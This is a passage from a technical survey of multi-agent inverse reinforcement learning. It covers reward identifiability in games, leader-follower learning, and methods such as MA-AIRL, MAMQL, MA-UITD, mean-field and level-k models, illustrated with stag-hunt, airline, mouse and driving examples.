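The exponent arises because the rivals act independently. Suppose a hunter has two partners, each of whom hunts stag half the time, so both do so in 25% of rounds. If each partner's probability rises to 0.6, both hunt stag in 36% of rounds. The separate effects of the two partners add up to 10 of the 11 percentage points of increase. Only the remaining point, $0.1^2$, provides information about a payoff that arises when both act together.

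With $n$ independent observations, the variance of an estimate is proportional to $1/(n\sigma^2)$, so $n$ must be proportional to $1/\eta^{2d}$ to keep the same precision, which gives the last column of the table. In simulations with one rival, Liu and Lin compared the confidence interval for a payoff difference that depends on the rival with the interval for one that does not. The first was twice as wide as the second when $\eta=0.6$ and 25 times as wide when $\eta=0.05$.

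The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they treat the opponents' estimated policies and the transition probabilities as if they were exact. In a simulation with two rivals and 8,000 markets, 95% confidence intervals covered the true value only 75% of the time for one type of payoff difference. Liu and Lin instead test each candidate payoff and keep those that the data do not reject. Their procedure accounts for the errors in the estimated policies and transitions, and its confidence sets covered the true payoffs in 95% of these simulations.

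### American Airlines and Southwest

Liu and Lin apply this procedure to American Airlines' decisions on whether to fly between pairs of large US cities in 2016–2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 combinations of route and quarter on 241 routes. The state consists of the level of demand (low, medium or high) and whether each airline flew the route in the previous quarter, which makes 12 states and 48 unknown payoffs. The formula requires three opponent policies. They use six groups of routes, divided by period and distance, as the different situations.

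Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data provide little evidence about how American would behave on routes without it. The equations have rank 42, but identifying the payoffs up to a constant requires rank 47. Among the payoff differences that depend on Southwest, even the most precisely estimated has a confidence interval $52.7\lambda$ wide, while all of American's observed choices span only $8.9\lambda$. Narrowing that interval to $8.9\lambda$ would take roughly 35 times as much information. Among the differences that do not depend on Southwest, the most precisely estimated has an interval $9.0\lambda$ wide. The test also does not reject a simpler model in which American ignores Southwest.

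Part of the variation in Southwest's behaviour is noise, because the typical group of routes has only eight observations per state. Liu and Lin repeated the comparison with five ways of dividing the data into states and groups, and in three of them Southwest's policy varied no more between groups than sampling noise would produce. Some of the remaining variation may come from the mix of routes. If long routes are more profitable for both airlines, Southwest will behave differently on them, but American's payoffs will also differ, which breaks the assumption that the payoffs are the same on every route. Liu and Lin therefore present the analysis as a check on what these data could reveal, not as an estimate of Southwest's effect on American.

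### An observer who chooses the opponent's policy

An observer who takes part in the game does not have to wait for varied opponents, because they can vary their own policy. The leader-follower games of the section on noisy responses have this feature, and Bergerault and colleagues study how a leader should use it. They do not require the leader to recover the follower's reward $r$ exactly. They call a reward strategically identifiable when the data are enough for the leader to plan well. The leader computes the best policy $\hat\mu$ under the estimated reward, and they measure its loss under the true one:

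$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\mu)=\max_{\mu}J(\mu)-J(\hat\mu),$$

where $J(\mu)$ is the leader's average payoff when the follower responds to $\mu$ with the logit rule. This differs from the Nash gap, which holds the other player's policy fixed. Here the follower adjusts to whatever the leader does.

A leader who never changes policy can also fail to meet this weaker standard, even with unlimited data. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability $2/3$, as in the mixed equilibrium, a hunter with $x=1$ and $y=-2$ and one with $x=-1$ and $y=2$ are both indifferent, so each hunts stag half the time. Suppose the partner wants the hunter to hunt stag. With the first hunter, the partner should always hunt stag, and at $\lambda=0.25$ the hunter then hunts stag 98% of the time. With the second, the partner should always hunt hare, and the hunter then hunts stag 99.97% of the time. A partner who mistakes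 one hunter for the other will choose the wrong policy, and the hunter will then hunt stag less than 2% of the time.

The proof by Bergerault and colleagues constructs such a pair of followers for any fixed leader policy. If the leader earns 1 when the follower takes the desired action and 0 otherwise, then for at least one of the two followers, the leader's loss exceeds

$$\frac13\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\lambda}}-\frac12\right)$$

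with probability at least one half, however long the record is. At $\lambda=0.25$, this is 0.16. The result concerns the worst case. If the follower's payoffs depend on only a few known features, a single policy can be enough, subject to the same kind of rank condition as in the previous section.

Their algorithm assumes that the follower's payoffs are linear in $d$ known features and that $\lambda$ is known. It starts with a warm-up phase that spreads the leader's play over a set of actions computed in advance. Then, in each round, the leader

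1. estimates the weights of the features by maximum likelihood from all responses so far,
2. computes, for each possible policy, the Fisher information that the follower's response to it would provide,
3. plays the policy whose information adds the most to what the leader already has, giving more weight to combinations of weights that are still uncertain.

This last step improves on the simplest rule that Chen and colleagues consider, which picks the action with the most total information in the current round, regardless of what the leader has already learned. In the stag hunt, a partner following that rule with accurate estimates would stay close to the policy that makes the hunter indifferent, which gives only one equation. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action reveals something about all the parameters. Under the rule of Bergerault and colleagues, the partner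 also starts near that policy, hunting stag about 68% of the time at $\lambda=0.25$. Once it knows the corresponding combination of $x$ and $y$ well, it switches to about 48%, close to the half-and-half partner from the beginning of this section. This is far enough from 68% to give a different equation, but not so far that the hunter always makes the same choice.

After $K$ rounds following the warm-up, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\lambda$ and the size of the payoffs. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the worst case. The proof uses a game in which the leader has $d$ actions and only one makes the follower more likely to do what the leader wants. The effect is so small that finding that action takes about $K$ rounds.

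The two bounds have the same dependence on $K$ but differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The paper also gives an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ for the average loss, which would close the gap, but the average-loss bound does not follow from the high-probability bound as stated.

The guarantee requires a long warm-up. Its length grows exponentially with the size of the payoffs relative to $\lambda$, because a nearly rational follower rarely makes an informative choice. If the bound on the weight vector's norm is four times $\lambda$, the exponential factor alone is about 3,000. In the experiments, a warm-up of 50 rounds or none made little difference.

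Bergerault and colleagues ran the anti-poaching test in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher responds by choosing one of 23 locations. The poacher's payoff depends on three features: the value of the location, the share of time the rangers cover it, and the product of the two. The team compared their algorithm with picking patrol policies at random and with methods that were given a fixed equilibrium to learn from.

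When the rangers' goal stayed the same, the algorithm matched or beat all the others over 50 runs, although a maximum-likelihood fit to a fixed optimal patrol came close. The algorithm had a clearer advantage when the rangers used the learned reward to plan for ten new goals, such as protecting particular areas, without observing the poacher again. The experiment tests efficiency more than the impossibility result, because with 23 locations and only three weights, a fixed patrol that covers some places more than others would normally be enough to identify the poacher's payoffs, given enough data.

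The benefit of choosing policies deliberately is clearer in a synthetic game where only one of the leader's actions affected the follower. The algorithm quickly found that action and learned the payoff. Leaders who chose policies at random learned much more slowly, and the difference grew with the number of actions that had no effect.

The guarantees cover only single-round games. In a Markov game, the leader would also have to steer play towards states where the follower's choices are informative, and the follower would respond to the future consequences of the leader's policy as well as the immediate ones. Bergerault and colleagues leave this case open.

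## Algorithms that learn a reward function for each agent

The estimators described so far start from a table of how often each agent takes each action in each state, which works for a game with few states. In a record of merging cars or foraging animals, hardly any state occurs twice, so the table would be almost empty. The algorithms in this section replace the table with functions that vary smoothly between states, usually neural networks. Each algorithm also makes an assumption about how the agents respond to one another, and an assumption that simplifies the computation may not describe the agents accurately.

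### MA-AIRL and agents who take turns

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MA-AIRL, which later methods still use as a baseline. They wanted a method for large games whose transition probabilities are unknown, and they began by changing the solution concept. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) defines the agents' policies only implicitly, as the solution of a set of equations. Yu and colleagues define the joint policy by a process instead. In a single-round game, the agents start from any joint action and take turns. Each agent, in its turn, sees the others' current actions and redraws its own with probability

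$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\!\big(R_i(a_i,a_{-i})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(R_i(a_i',a_{-i})/\lambda\big)}.$$

After many turns, the distribution over joint actions converges to the same limit from any starting point. Yu and colleagues call this limit the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game with several steps, they work backwards from the last step and replace the rewards with action values that include the entropy bonus. They set $\lambda=1$ throughout.

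Unlike in the QRE, each agent here responds to the others' actual actions, not to their probabilities. This resembles the noisy response to the last action described earlier, except that the agents take turns instead of moving simultaneously. In the stag hunt at $\lambda=1$, the process ends with both agents hunting hare 61% of the time, both hunting stag 22% and each hunting a different animal 17%. In the QRE at the same temperature, they hunt different animals 32% of the time.

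If real hunters behaved like this, an observer could recover both gains from one record. The log-odds of stag are 1 in the rounds when the partner hunts stag and $-2$ in the rounds when the partner hunts hare, which are $x$ and $y$. The ambiguity of the previous sections disappears because the hunter's choice varies with the partner's action. But hunters who choose simultaneously cannot respond to each other's action in the same round. If they play the QRE at $\lambda=0.25$, each hunts stag 97.6% of the time whatever the partner does in that round, and an observer who assumed turn-taking would conclude that $x=y=0.929$.

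Even with turn-taking, the joint distribution usually has no formula, so the observer cannot compute the likelihood of a record. Yu and colleagues instead maximise the pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability of its own action given the others' actions. They prove that this estimate approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate as the record grows.

The proof requires the agents' response rules to be compatible, meaning that they are all conditional distributions of a single joint distribution. Agents who share one reward satisfy this condition, as do the two hunters, but agents with opposed aims may not. Suppose one player gets 1 when two coins match and $-1$ when they differ, and the other gets the reverse. At $\lambda=1$, whoever moved last has their preferred result 88% of the time. If the second player always moves last before the observer looks, the coins differ in 88%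 of the records, and the observer would then infer that the first player also wants them to differ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the incompatible case and cite results showing that the error is small when the response rules come from a large dataset, but opposed rewards can produce rules that are far from compatible.

### How the adversarial training works

To fit rewards in large games, MA-AIRL trains two things for each agent against each other: a policy, and a classifier called the discriminator that estimates whether a transition came from the demonstrations or from the policy. The discriminator has a special form,

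$$D_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i}+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The network $g_i$ is the reward estimate, and $h_i$ is a potential that should absorb any shaping. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies in a simulator and record what happens.
2. Adjust $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that $D_i$ is high for demonstrated transitions and low for simulated ones.
3. Reward each agent with $g_i$, or with $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$.
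4. Improve each policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so $D_i=1/2$ and $f_i=\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. Substituting the formula for $f_i$ gives

$$g_i(s,a_i)=\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+h_i(s)-\gamma\,h_i(s').$$

With $h_i$ as the value function, this is the equation for the average reward in a QRE at $\lambda=1$, except for the average over next states. In the algorithm as printed, $g_i$ depends only on the agent's own action, so it can represent only an average over the other agents' play. For the hunters who choose stag 97.6% of the time, $g_i$ would give a gain from stag of 3.71 (0.929 divided by the true $\lambda$ of 0.25), whatever the partner does.

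The split between $g_i$ and $h_i$ comes from a single-agent method. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable assumptions, the two functions in that method recover the reward and the value function up to a constant. Those assumptions are harder to meet in a game. The other agents' choices make the next state random to agent $i$, but at the end of training $f_i$ must equal $\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ for every next state that can occur, so $h_i$ must take the same value in all of them. If this makes $h_i$ constant everywhere, $g_i$ has to represent an action's long-term advantage as well as its immediate reward. In practice, training stops before this point, and a penalty on parameter size also affects the result.

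Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on small simulated worlds in which agents move between landmarks. The demonstrations were 200 episodes of 50 steps each from policies trained on the true rewards. They compared it with MA-GAIL, an imitation method whose discriminator has no separate reward term and ends up outputting 1/2 for every action. The table gives average returns in two cooperative tasks.

| | Three agents cover three landmarks | A speaker guides a listener |
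|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random play | −391.3 | −125.8 |

In a third task, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. Against the demonstrators' adversary, the MA-AIRL agent did as well as the demonstrator (−6.79 versus −6.80). The demonstrator scored −7.37 against the MA-AIRL adversary, which therefore defended better than the adversary it had learned from. MA-AIRL's learned rewards in this task had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In the landmark task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell as its discriminator became uninformative, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

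These results concern rewards in the same game, with simulated experts. Later variants mostly address scale and setting. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists versions that add attention to MA-GAIL's policies, share parameters between agents, or distribute the training.

### MAMQL and values averaged over opponents

MA-AIRL has to retrain every policy each time the rewards change, which is slow and can be unstable. Haynam and colleagues proposed MAMQL in 2025 to avoid this. For each agent, it learns the action value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, averaged over the other agents' policies. The logit rule then gives the agent's policy, and the corresponding log-sum-exp formula gives the state value $V_i(s)$. The average reward is $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_i(s')]$. One network therefore determines both a policy and a reward that fits it, and the algorithm needs no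 discriminator.

The simplest way to fit $\bar Q_i$ is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means making $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-V_i(s)$ as large as possible on average. Along a discounted trajectory, the terms in $V_i$ cancel except at the start, so the same objective reads

$$\mathbb E_{\text{demo}}\big[\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma V_i(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s_0)\big].$$

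The first term is the inferred reward along the demonstrations, and the second is the value the agent could get from the starting state, including the bonus for randomness. When the reward fits well, the demonstrated behaviour scores nearly as high as the best possible behaviour. MA-AIRL estimates the second term by training a policy, but here it can be computed from a formula.

The formula sums over an agent's actions, so MAMQL requires discrete actions. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping also have the same likelihood, so the data cannot determine which one is correct. Because $\bar Q_i$ is an average over the other agents' actions, MAMQL uses a separate loss to learn an explicit reward function. Its published training procedure also draws additional episodes from the learned policies.

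Haynam and colleagues found that MAMQL outperformed earlier multi-agent methods in three simulated domains. Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results when they used MAMQL as a baseline for their own method, MA-UITD. MAMQL obtained five times as much reward as MA-AIRL in one game but less in a cooperative landmark task, and the rewards it learned had almost no correlation with the true ones.

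### MA-UITD step by step

MA-UITD needs only a fixed record of joint behaviour. This matters for animal data, since nobody has an accurate simulator of a mouse. The method starts by restricting the reward to the state in which the agents arrive:

$$R_i(s,\mathbf a,s')=r_i(s')=\Phi(s')\cdot w_i.$$

The neural network $\Phi$ computes state features that all agents share, and $w_i$ represents agent $i$'s preferences over them. Because the reward depends only on the state, the number of unknown rewards falls from $NMK$ to $N$, where $N$ is the number of states, $M$ the number of actions for the agent and $K$ the number for its partner. This reduction is large when the states are positions in an arena, but it disappears when the state has to record every agent's last action, as in a repeated stag hunt, because each joint action then leads to a different state.

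Each agent holds a belief $\mu_i$ about what the others will do in each state. If the belief matches their actual policies, the model is a QRE, and if it assumes less sophisticated opponents, the model describes the level-$k$ reasoning of the next section. Zhang and colleagues assume that the belief matches the recorded behaviour, so they can use the others' recorded actions as samples from it and don't need to model the opponents separately.

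The central quantity is the successor feature, the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking an action:

$$\psi_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_{i,0}=a_i\Big],\qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i.$$

The expectation averages over the others' actions under the agent's belief. Suppose the two features are being in the food zone and being near the partner. Going to the zone gives expected feature totals of 3 and 1, and following the partner gives 1 and 6. An animal with weights of 1 and 0.1 values these actions at 3.1 and 1.6, so it goes to the zone. An animal with weights of 0.1 and 1 values them at 1.3 and 6.1, so it follows the partner. The successor features are the same for both animals, and only $w_i$ differs.

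Training alternates between two losses, and the reward comes out at the end:

1. The contrastive loss compares the action the agent took with $K$ alternatives. It is small when the action taken has the highest score $\bar Q_i$ of the set. Each update adjusts $\psi_i$ and $w_i$. With discrete actions, the method uses the ordinary likelihood over all actions instead.
2. The temporal-difference loss makes the successor features consistent over time. For each recorded step, it pulls $\psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})$ towards $\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})$, using the action the agent actually took next. Each update adjusts $\Phi$ and $\psi_i$.
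3. After training, the reward of a state is $\Phi(s)\cdot w_i$.

The temporal-difference loss uses recorded next states, which are samples from the transition probabilities, in place of the probabilities themselves. The contrastive loss is needed because, when actions are continuous, the logit rule's denominator becomes an integral that has no closed form in general.

The choice of alternatives in the contrastive loss can distort the values. Zhang and colleagues draw them from the agent's own actions elsewhere in the record, and the loss as printed does not correct for how common each action is. The best-fitting scores then measure how much more often the agent takes an action in this state than it does overall. An agent that behaves the same way in every state would appear indifferent between all its actions, however strongly it preferred some of them. Drawing the alternatives uniformly,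 or subtracting the logarithm of how often each one is drawn, would fix this.

### Results in simulated games

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with the two earlier methods on three games with discrete actions. In the first, two agents cover two landmarks. In the second, an adversary pushes another agent away from its target. The third, Gems, is close to a stag hunt. Each agent can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6, which ends the episode. The table gives average returns, with the correlation between learned and true rewards in brackets.

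| Game | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | −21.6 | −22.1 (0.64) | −28.1 (−0.14) | −21.8 (0.94) |
| Pushing, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.56) |
| Pushing, other agent | −7.23 | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) | −7.32 (0.85) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) | 2.95 (0.71) |

MA-UITD did best throughout. Zhang and colleagues gave all three methods the same inputs and tuned the settings of each. But in the landmark game, the reward network's inputs were the distances between agents and landmarks, which also make up the true reward. Someone studying an unfamiliar animal would not know which inputs to supply.

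The Gems demonstrations mixed cooperative and competitive episodes in equal parts. The algorithms treat this mixture as a single policy, so each agent seems to head for the purple gem half the time at the start of an episode, much like the hunters who follow a shared coin toss. Observing the two kinds of episode separately would have shown two equilibria, which narrows the feasible set of reward functions. The purple gem made up 51% of the gems collected by MAMQL's agents and 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's, while MA-AIRL's agents never collected it.

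The tests with continuous actions did not compare MA-UITD with other algorithms. Its learned rewards had a correlation with the true rewards of 0.83 in the landmark game, about 0.65 in Gems and 0.34 for the adversary in the pushing game. The learned adversary earned −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the demonstrator. In Gems, the learned agents earned 3.98 and the demonstrators 3.34. This higher return means that the agents behaved differently from the demonstrators, presumably by cooperating more often, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as matching the demonstrators.

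### Leaders and followers

The recordings were of pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same zone. With training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. Zhang and colleagues restricted each animal's reward function to a sum of three terms, one each for its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' reward functions depended mostly on their own position, while the followers' rose sharply when the partner was close. In a test on five pairs, followers valued closeness more than leaders did at a short distance chosen for comparison ($P=0.026$).

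The result could mean that followers like company, but a follower that cares only about food also has a reason to stay close, since both animals must reach the same zone to get it. The temporal-difference loss is supposed to separate immediate reward from such long-term benefits, but a sum of separate functions of the two positions cannot express the condition that both mice are in the zone. The distance term may partly stand in for that condition. The follower may also be using the leader as a clue to where the food is, in which case the animals differ in their beliefs and not their rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work. They also warn that the inferred rewards of states the animals rarely visited depend mostly on the network and its penalties.

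### Cars and other continuous motion

Engineers usually know the equations of motion for cars and robots, so an algorithm can use them instead of a simulator. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) approximates the game near each demonstrated trajectory by one with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The equilibria of such games can be computed directly, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

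Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, work with costs, which are negative rewards, and assume what amounts to a QRE with continuous actions. When the motion is linear and the costs quadratic, each agent's policy is a normal distribution. Its mean is a linear function of the state, and its covariance is the inverse of how steeply the agent's total cost rises around the best action:

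$$\Sigma_i=\lambda\,\big(R_{ii}+B_i^{\top}Z_iB_i\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $R_{ii}$ measures the direct cost of acting, $B_i$ the effect of the action on the state, and $Z_i$ the curvature of future costs. A driver whose actions vary little must have a high cost for deviating, just as a rare action in a discrete game implies a large shortfall. As in the discrete case, the data determine the costs only relative to $\lambda$, which is set to 1.

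For curved motion or non-quadratic costs, Mehr and colleagues solve a linear-quadratic approximation, simulate the resulting trajectory, and repeat around the new trajectory until it stops changing. To infer each agent's cost, they write it as a weighted sum of known features and adjust the weights until the model's average features match the recorded ones. For example, if the recorded drivers stay further apart than the modelled ones, the weight on closeness goes up. The method updates one agent at a time and recomputes the equilibrium after each update, because every agent's behaviour depends on everyone's costs.

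They compared this with a single-agent method that treats other agents as moving obstacles. That method attributes the whole gap between two agents to each of them, even when the other gave way. In two simulated tests with two agents, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of closeness (zero for identical distributions) was 0.04 and 0.06 for the game-theoretic method and 1.77 and 1.09 for the single-agent method. However, the simulated agents followed the same equilibrium that the game-theoretic method assumes.

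The test on real drivers used 87 merges at one motorway on-ramp in China. The game-theoretic method predicted positions and reproduced average speeds better than the obstacle method, and it predicted positions about as well as a hand-designed car-following model fitted to the same data. But the average gap between the merging car and the car behind it was 8.7 metres in its simulations, compared with 7.0 in those of the obstacle method and 7.4 in the recorded data. The gap depends on how the two drivers interact, so the test is only weak evidence that the learned costs describe that interaction correctly.

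More recent work extends the problem to games with no end time, in which the noise varies with the state and the agents' controls (*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, 2026), and combines inference with planning (*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, 2026).

### Searching for a reward that leaves nothing to gain

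Goktas and colleagues in 2024 formulated the inverse problem as a min-max problem, which applies the definition of Nash equilibrium directly. For an observed joint policy $\pi$ and rewards with parameters $\theta$, one version is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_i\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(\theta)-V_i^{\pi}(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the sum of the most each agent could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly when $\theta$ is feasible. It splits into one ordinary reinforcement learning problem per agent because the others' policies stay fixed. If the rewards are linear in $\theta$, the gain from each deviation is also linear in $\theta$. The inner maximum is then convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions, so gradient descent on $\theta$ cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

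The formulation makes the search easier but does not narrow the set of solutions. For two identical hunters who always hunt stag, the objective is $2\max(0,-x)$, which is zero everywhere in the half-plane $x\ge0$. A search that starts at $x=-1$ will stop near $x=0$, where the hunters are almost indifferent, and never change $y$.

An observer who is also a player must infer the opponent's reward while learning how to play. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as nested optimization problems. The inner loop fits the opponent's reward to the players' latest encounters by maximum likelihood. The outer loop adjusts the learner's part of the joint policy to raise the learner's true return, taking into account how the inner estimate will change. The exact gradient for the outer loop contains second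 derivatives that require computation proportional to the square of an encounter's length. Mao and colleagues approximate them from a few random perturbations, which requires computation proportional to the length, and prove convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds.

The learner's own policy changes from round to round, so the opponent faces different partners, and this variation identifies the opponent's reward. But each inner loop fits only the latest batch of encounters, so earlier batches affect the next estimate only through its starting point (Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm uses all the responses collected so far). This inner-loop method also assumes that a pair of rewards determines one joint policy, which is false in the stag hunt at low noise.

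### Large populations

Averaging over the others' actions removes the joint action from the agent's value function, but the value function still depends on the joint state, and the reward may still depend on the joint action. A hundred agents with five actions each have about $10^{70}$ joint actions, too many to observe them all or store a reward for each, so some approximation is unavoidable. The usual one assumes that the agents are interchangeable and that each agent's reward depends on the others only through the distribution of the population.

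Mean-field games model the limit of infinitely many agents. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of the population in state $x$. An agent in state $x$ that takes action $a$ receives $r(x,a,\mu)$ and moves with probabilities $p(\cdot\mid x,a,\mu)$. One agent has no influence on $\mu$, so each agent faces a single-agent problem when $\mu$ is fixed. A stationary mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a distribution where the policy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution stays constant when everyone follows the policy. Under standard assumptions, this equilibrium approximates a Nash equilibrium of a large finite population.

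Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, infer rewards from such an equilibrium. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the population distribution $\mu_E$ and the long-run averages of some features of behaviour. Among all policies that keep the population at $\mu_E$ and reproduce these averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy. Written in terms of how often agents take each action in each state, this is a convex problem, because $\mu_E$ is known and both conditions are linear. When the reward is linear in the features, the solution has the form

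$$\pi(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\theta\cdot\varphi(x,a,\mu_E)+\sum_z p(z\mid x,a,\mu_E)\,h(z)\Big).$$

Matching the features determines the weights $\theta$, and the condition that the population stays at $\mu_E$ determines $h$. In the logit rule, the value of the next state takes the place of $h$. This value and $h$ coincide when the agents follow the logit rule for a reward built from these features. Otherwise the policy is a logit response only to a reward that adds a separate bonus for each state, and the weights alone do not explain the behaviour.

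Alkır and colleagues maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, so distant rewards count as much as near ones. The usual proofs of convergence need the discount factor because it shrinks errors at every step. To replace it, Alkır and colleagues assume that from every state and action, some minimum part of the transition probability goes to one common distribution. Subtracting this part leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1, which shrinks errors as a discount factor would. They also extend the method to a much larger class of rewards built from kernels, which need no fixed list of features. In simulations of spreading malware and of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'.

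Matching policies at $\mu_E$ does not show how the reward changes with the population. If 97.6% of a large population of randomly matched hunters hunt stag, a perfect record gives only the familiar equation $0.976x+0.024y=0.929$ at $\lambda=0.25$. The features can supply the missing information only if the assumed dependence on $\mu$ is correct. Earlier mean-field methods make other assumptions. Alkır and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues (2018), for example, reduce the population to a single decision maker, which works only if everyone shares one reward.

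The table lists what each method needs besides the demonstrations.

| Method | Simulator | Transition probabilities | Actions | Assumption about play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | Yes | Unknown | Discrete or continuous | Agents take turns making noisy responses |
| MAMQL | Yes, for additional episodes | Unknown | Discrete | Noisy responses to the others' average play |
| MA-UITD | No | Unknown | Discrete or bounded continuous | Noisy responses to beliefs that match the record |
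| Neumeyer and colleagues | No | Known | Continuous | A specified equilibrium, approximated near the demonstrations |
| Mehr and colleagues | No | Known | Continuous | QRE |
| Min-max formulation | Yes, unless the transition probabilities are known | Known or sampled | Discrete or continuous | Nash equilibrium |
| Alkır and colleagues | No | Known | Discrete | Stationary equilibrium of a large population of interchangeable agents |

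## Agents that reason only a few steps or hold beliefs about each other

Most of the methods described so far assume that agents' expectations of one another are correct. In a QRE, each agent responds to the others' actual policies, and Zhang and colleagues assume that each mouse's belief about its partner matches the partner's recorded behaviour. Agents who have dealt with each other for a long time may have nearly correct expectations, but two drivers who meet once at a motorway on-ramp have had no chance to learn what the other will do.

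Some models let each agent reason about the others for only a few steps. Others give each agent an explicit belief about its companions' goals, which it updates as it watches them. The observer then has to infer the number of reasoning steps or the beliefs as well as the reward.

### Quantal level-k reasoning

In a level-k model, a level-0 agent follows a simple rule that ignores how the others reason. A level-1 agent believes that everyone else is at level 0 and responds to that, a level-2 agent believes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the quantal version the responses are noisy, as in a QRE:

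$$\pi_i^{k}(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(Q_i^{k}(s,a_i)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(Q_i^{k}(s,a_i')/\lambda\big)},$$

$$Q_i^{k}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}^{k-1}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\max_{a_i'}Q_i^{k}(s',a_i')\Big].$$

The superscript $k-1$ on the others' policies means that the policy at each level depends only on the level below. In a QRE, by contrast, the same policy $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equations, so they have to be solved all at once. The maximum in the second formula means that the agent plans as if it will make no mistakes later, a common simplification.

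Suppose that a level-0 hunter in the stag hunt picks an animal at random. At $\lambda=0.25$, the next levels are as follows.

| Level | Believed chance that the partner hunts stag | Average gain from stag, $3q-2$ | Chance of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −1.64 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | −2.00 | 0.0003 |

By level 3, the hunters have nearly reached the QRE in which both hunt hares. Level-k reasoning follows the same process of responding to each other that leads to an equilibrium, but stops after k steps.

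Stopping after a few levels of reasoning saves computation. Each level requires solving one single-agent planning problem per agent, so two agents and two levels above the base require four. A QRE solver has to keep adjusting the policies until they stop changing, which may take many rounds or never happen. The saving matters for inference because the observer must repeat the calculation for every candidate reward.

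The model also predicts exactly one policy per level, whereas the stag hunt has three QREs at this temperature. But the prediction depends on the level-0 rule. If level-0 hunters chose stag 80% of the time, level 1 would choose it 83% of the time and level 2 88%, and higher levels would approach the equilibrium at 97.6%. The researcher therefore has to specify how level-0 hunters behave instead of which equilibrium the hunters are playing.

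The assumed level also changes the inferred reward. Suppose that an observer sees a hunter choose stag 11.9% of the time and knows that $x$, the gain from stag when the partner hunts stag, is 1. If the hunter is at level 1, $y$ (the gain from stag when the partner hunts hare) must be $-2$. If the hunter is at level 2 and believes that the partner has the same gains, $y=-1.31$. If the hunters are in a QRE, $y=-0.70$. The estimated loss from hunting stag alone therefore varies almost threefold depending on how the hunter is assumed to reason.

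### Inferring the reward and the level together

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, treat the level as a hidden property of each agent and infer it along with the reward. They assume that an agent's level stays fixed during one encounter. For a candidate reward with parameters $\omega$, the observer starts with equal probabilities for all levels and updates them after every action:

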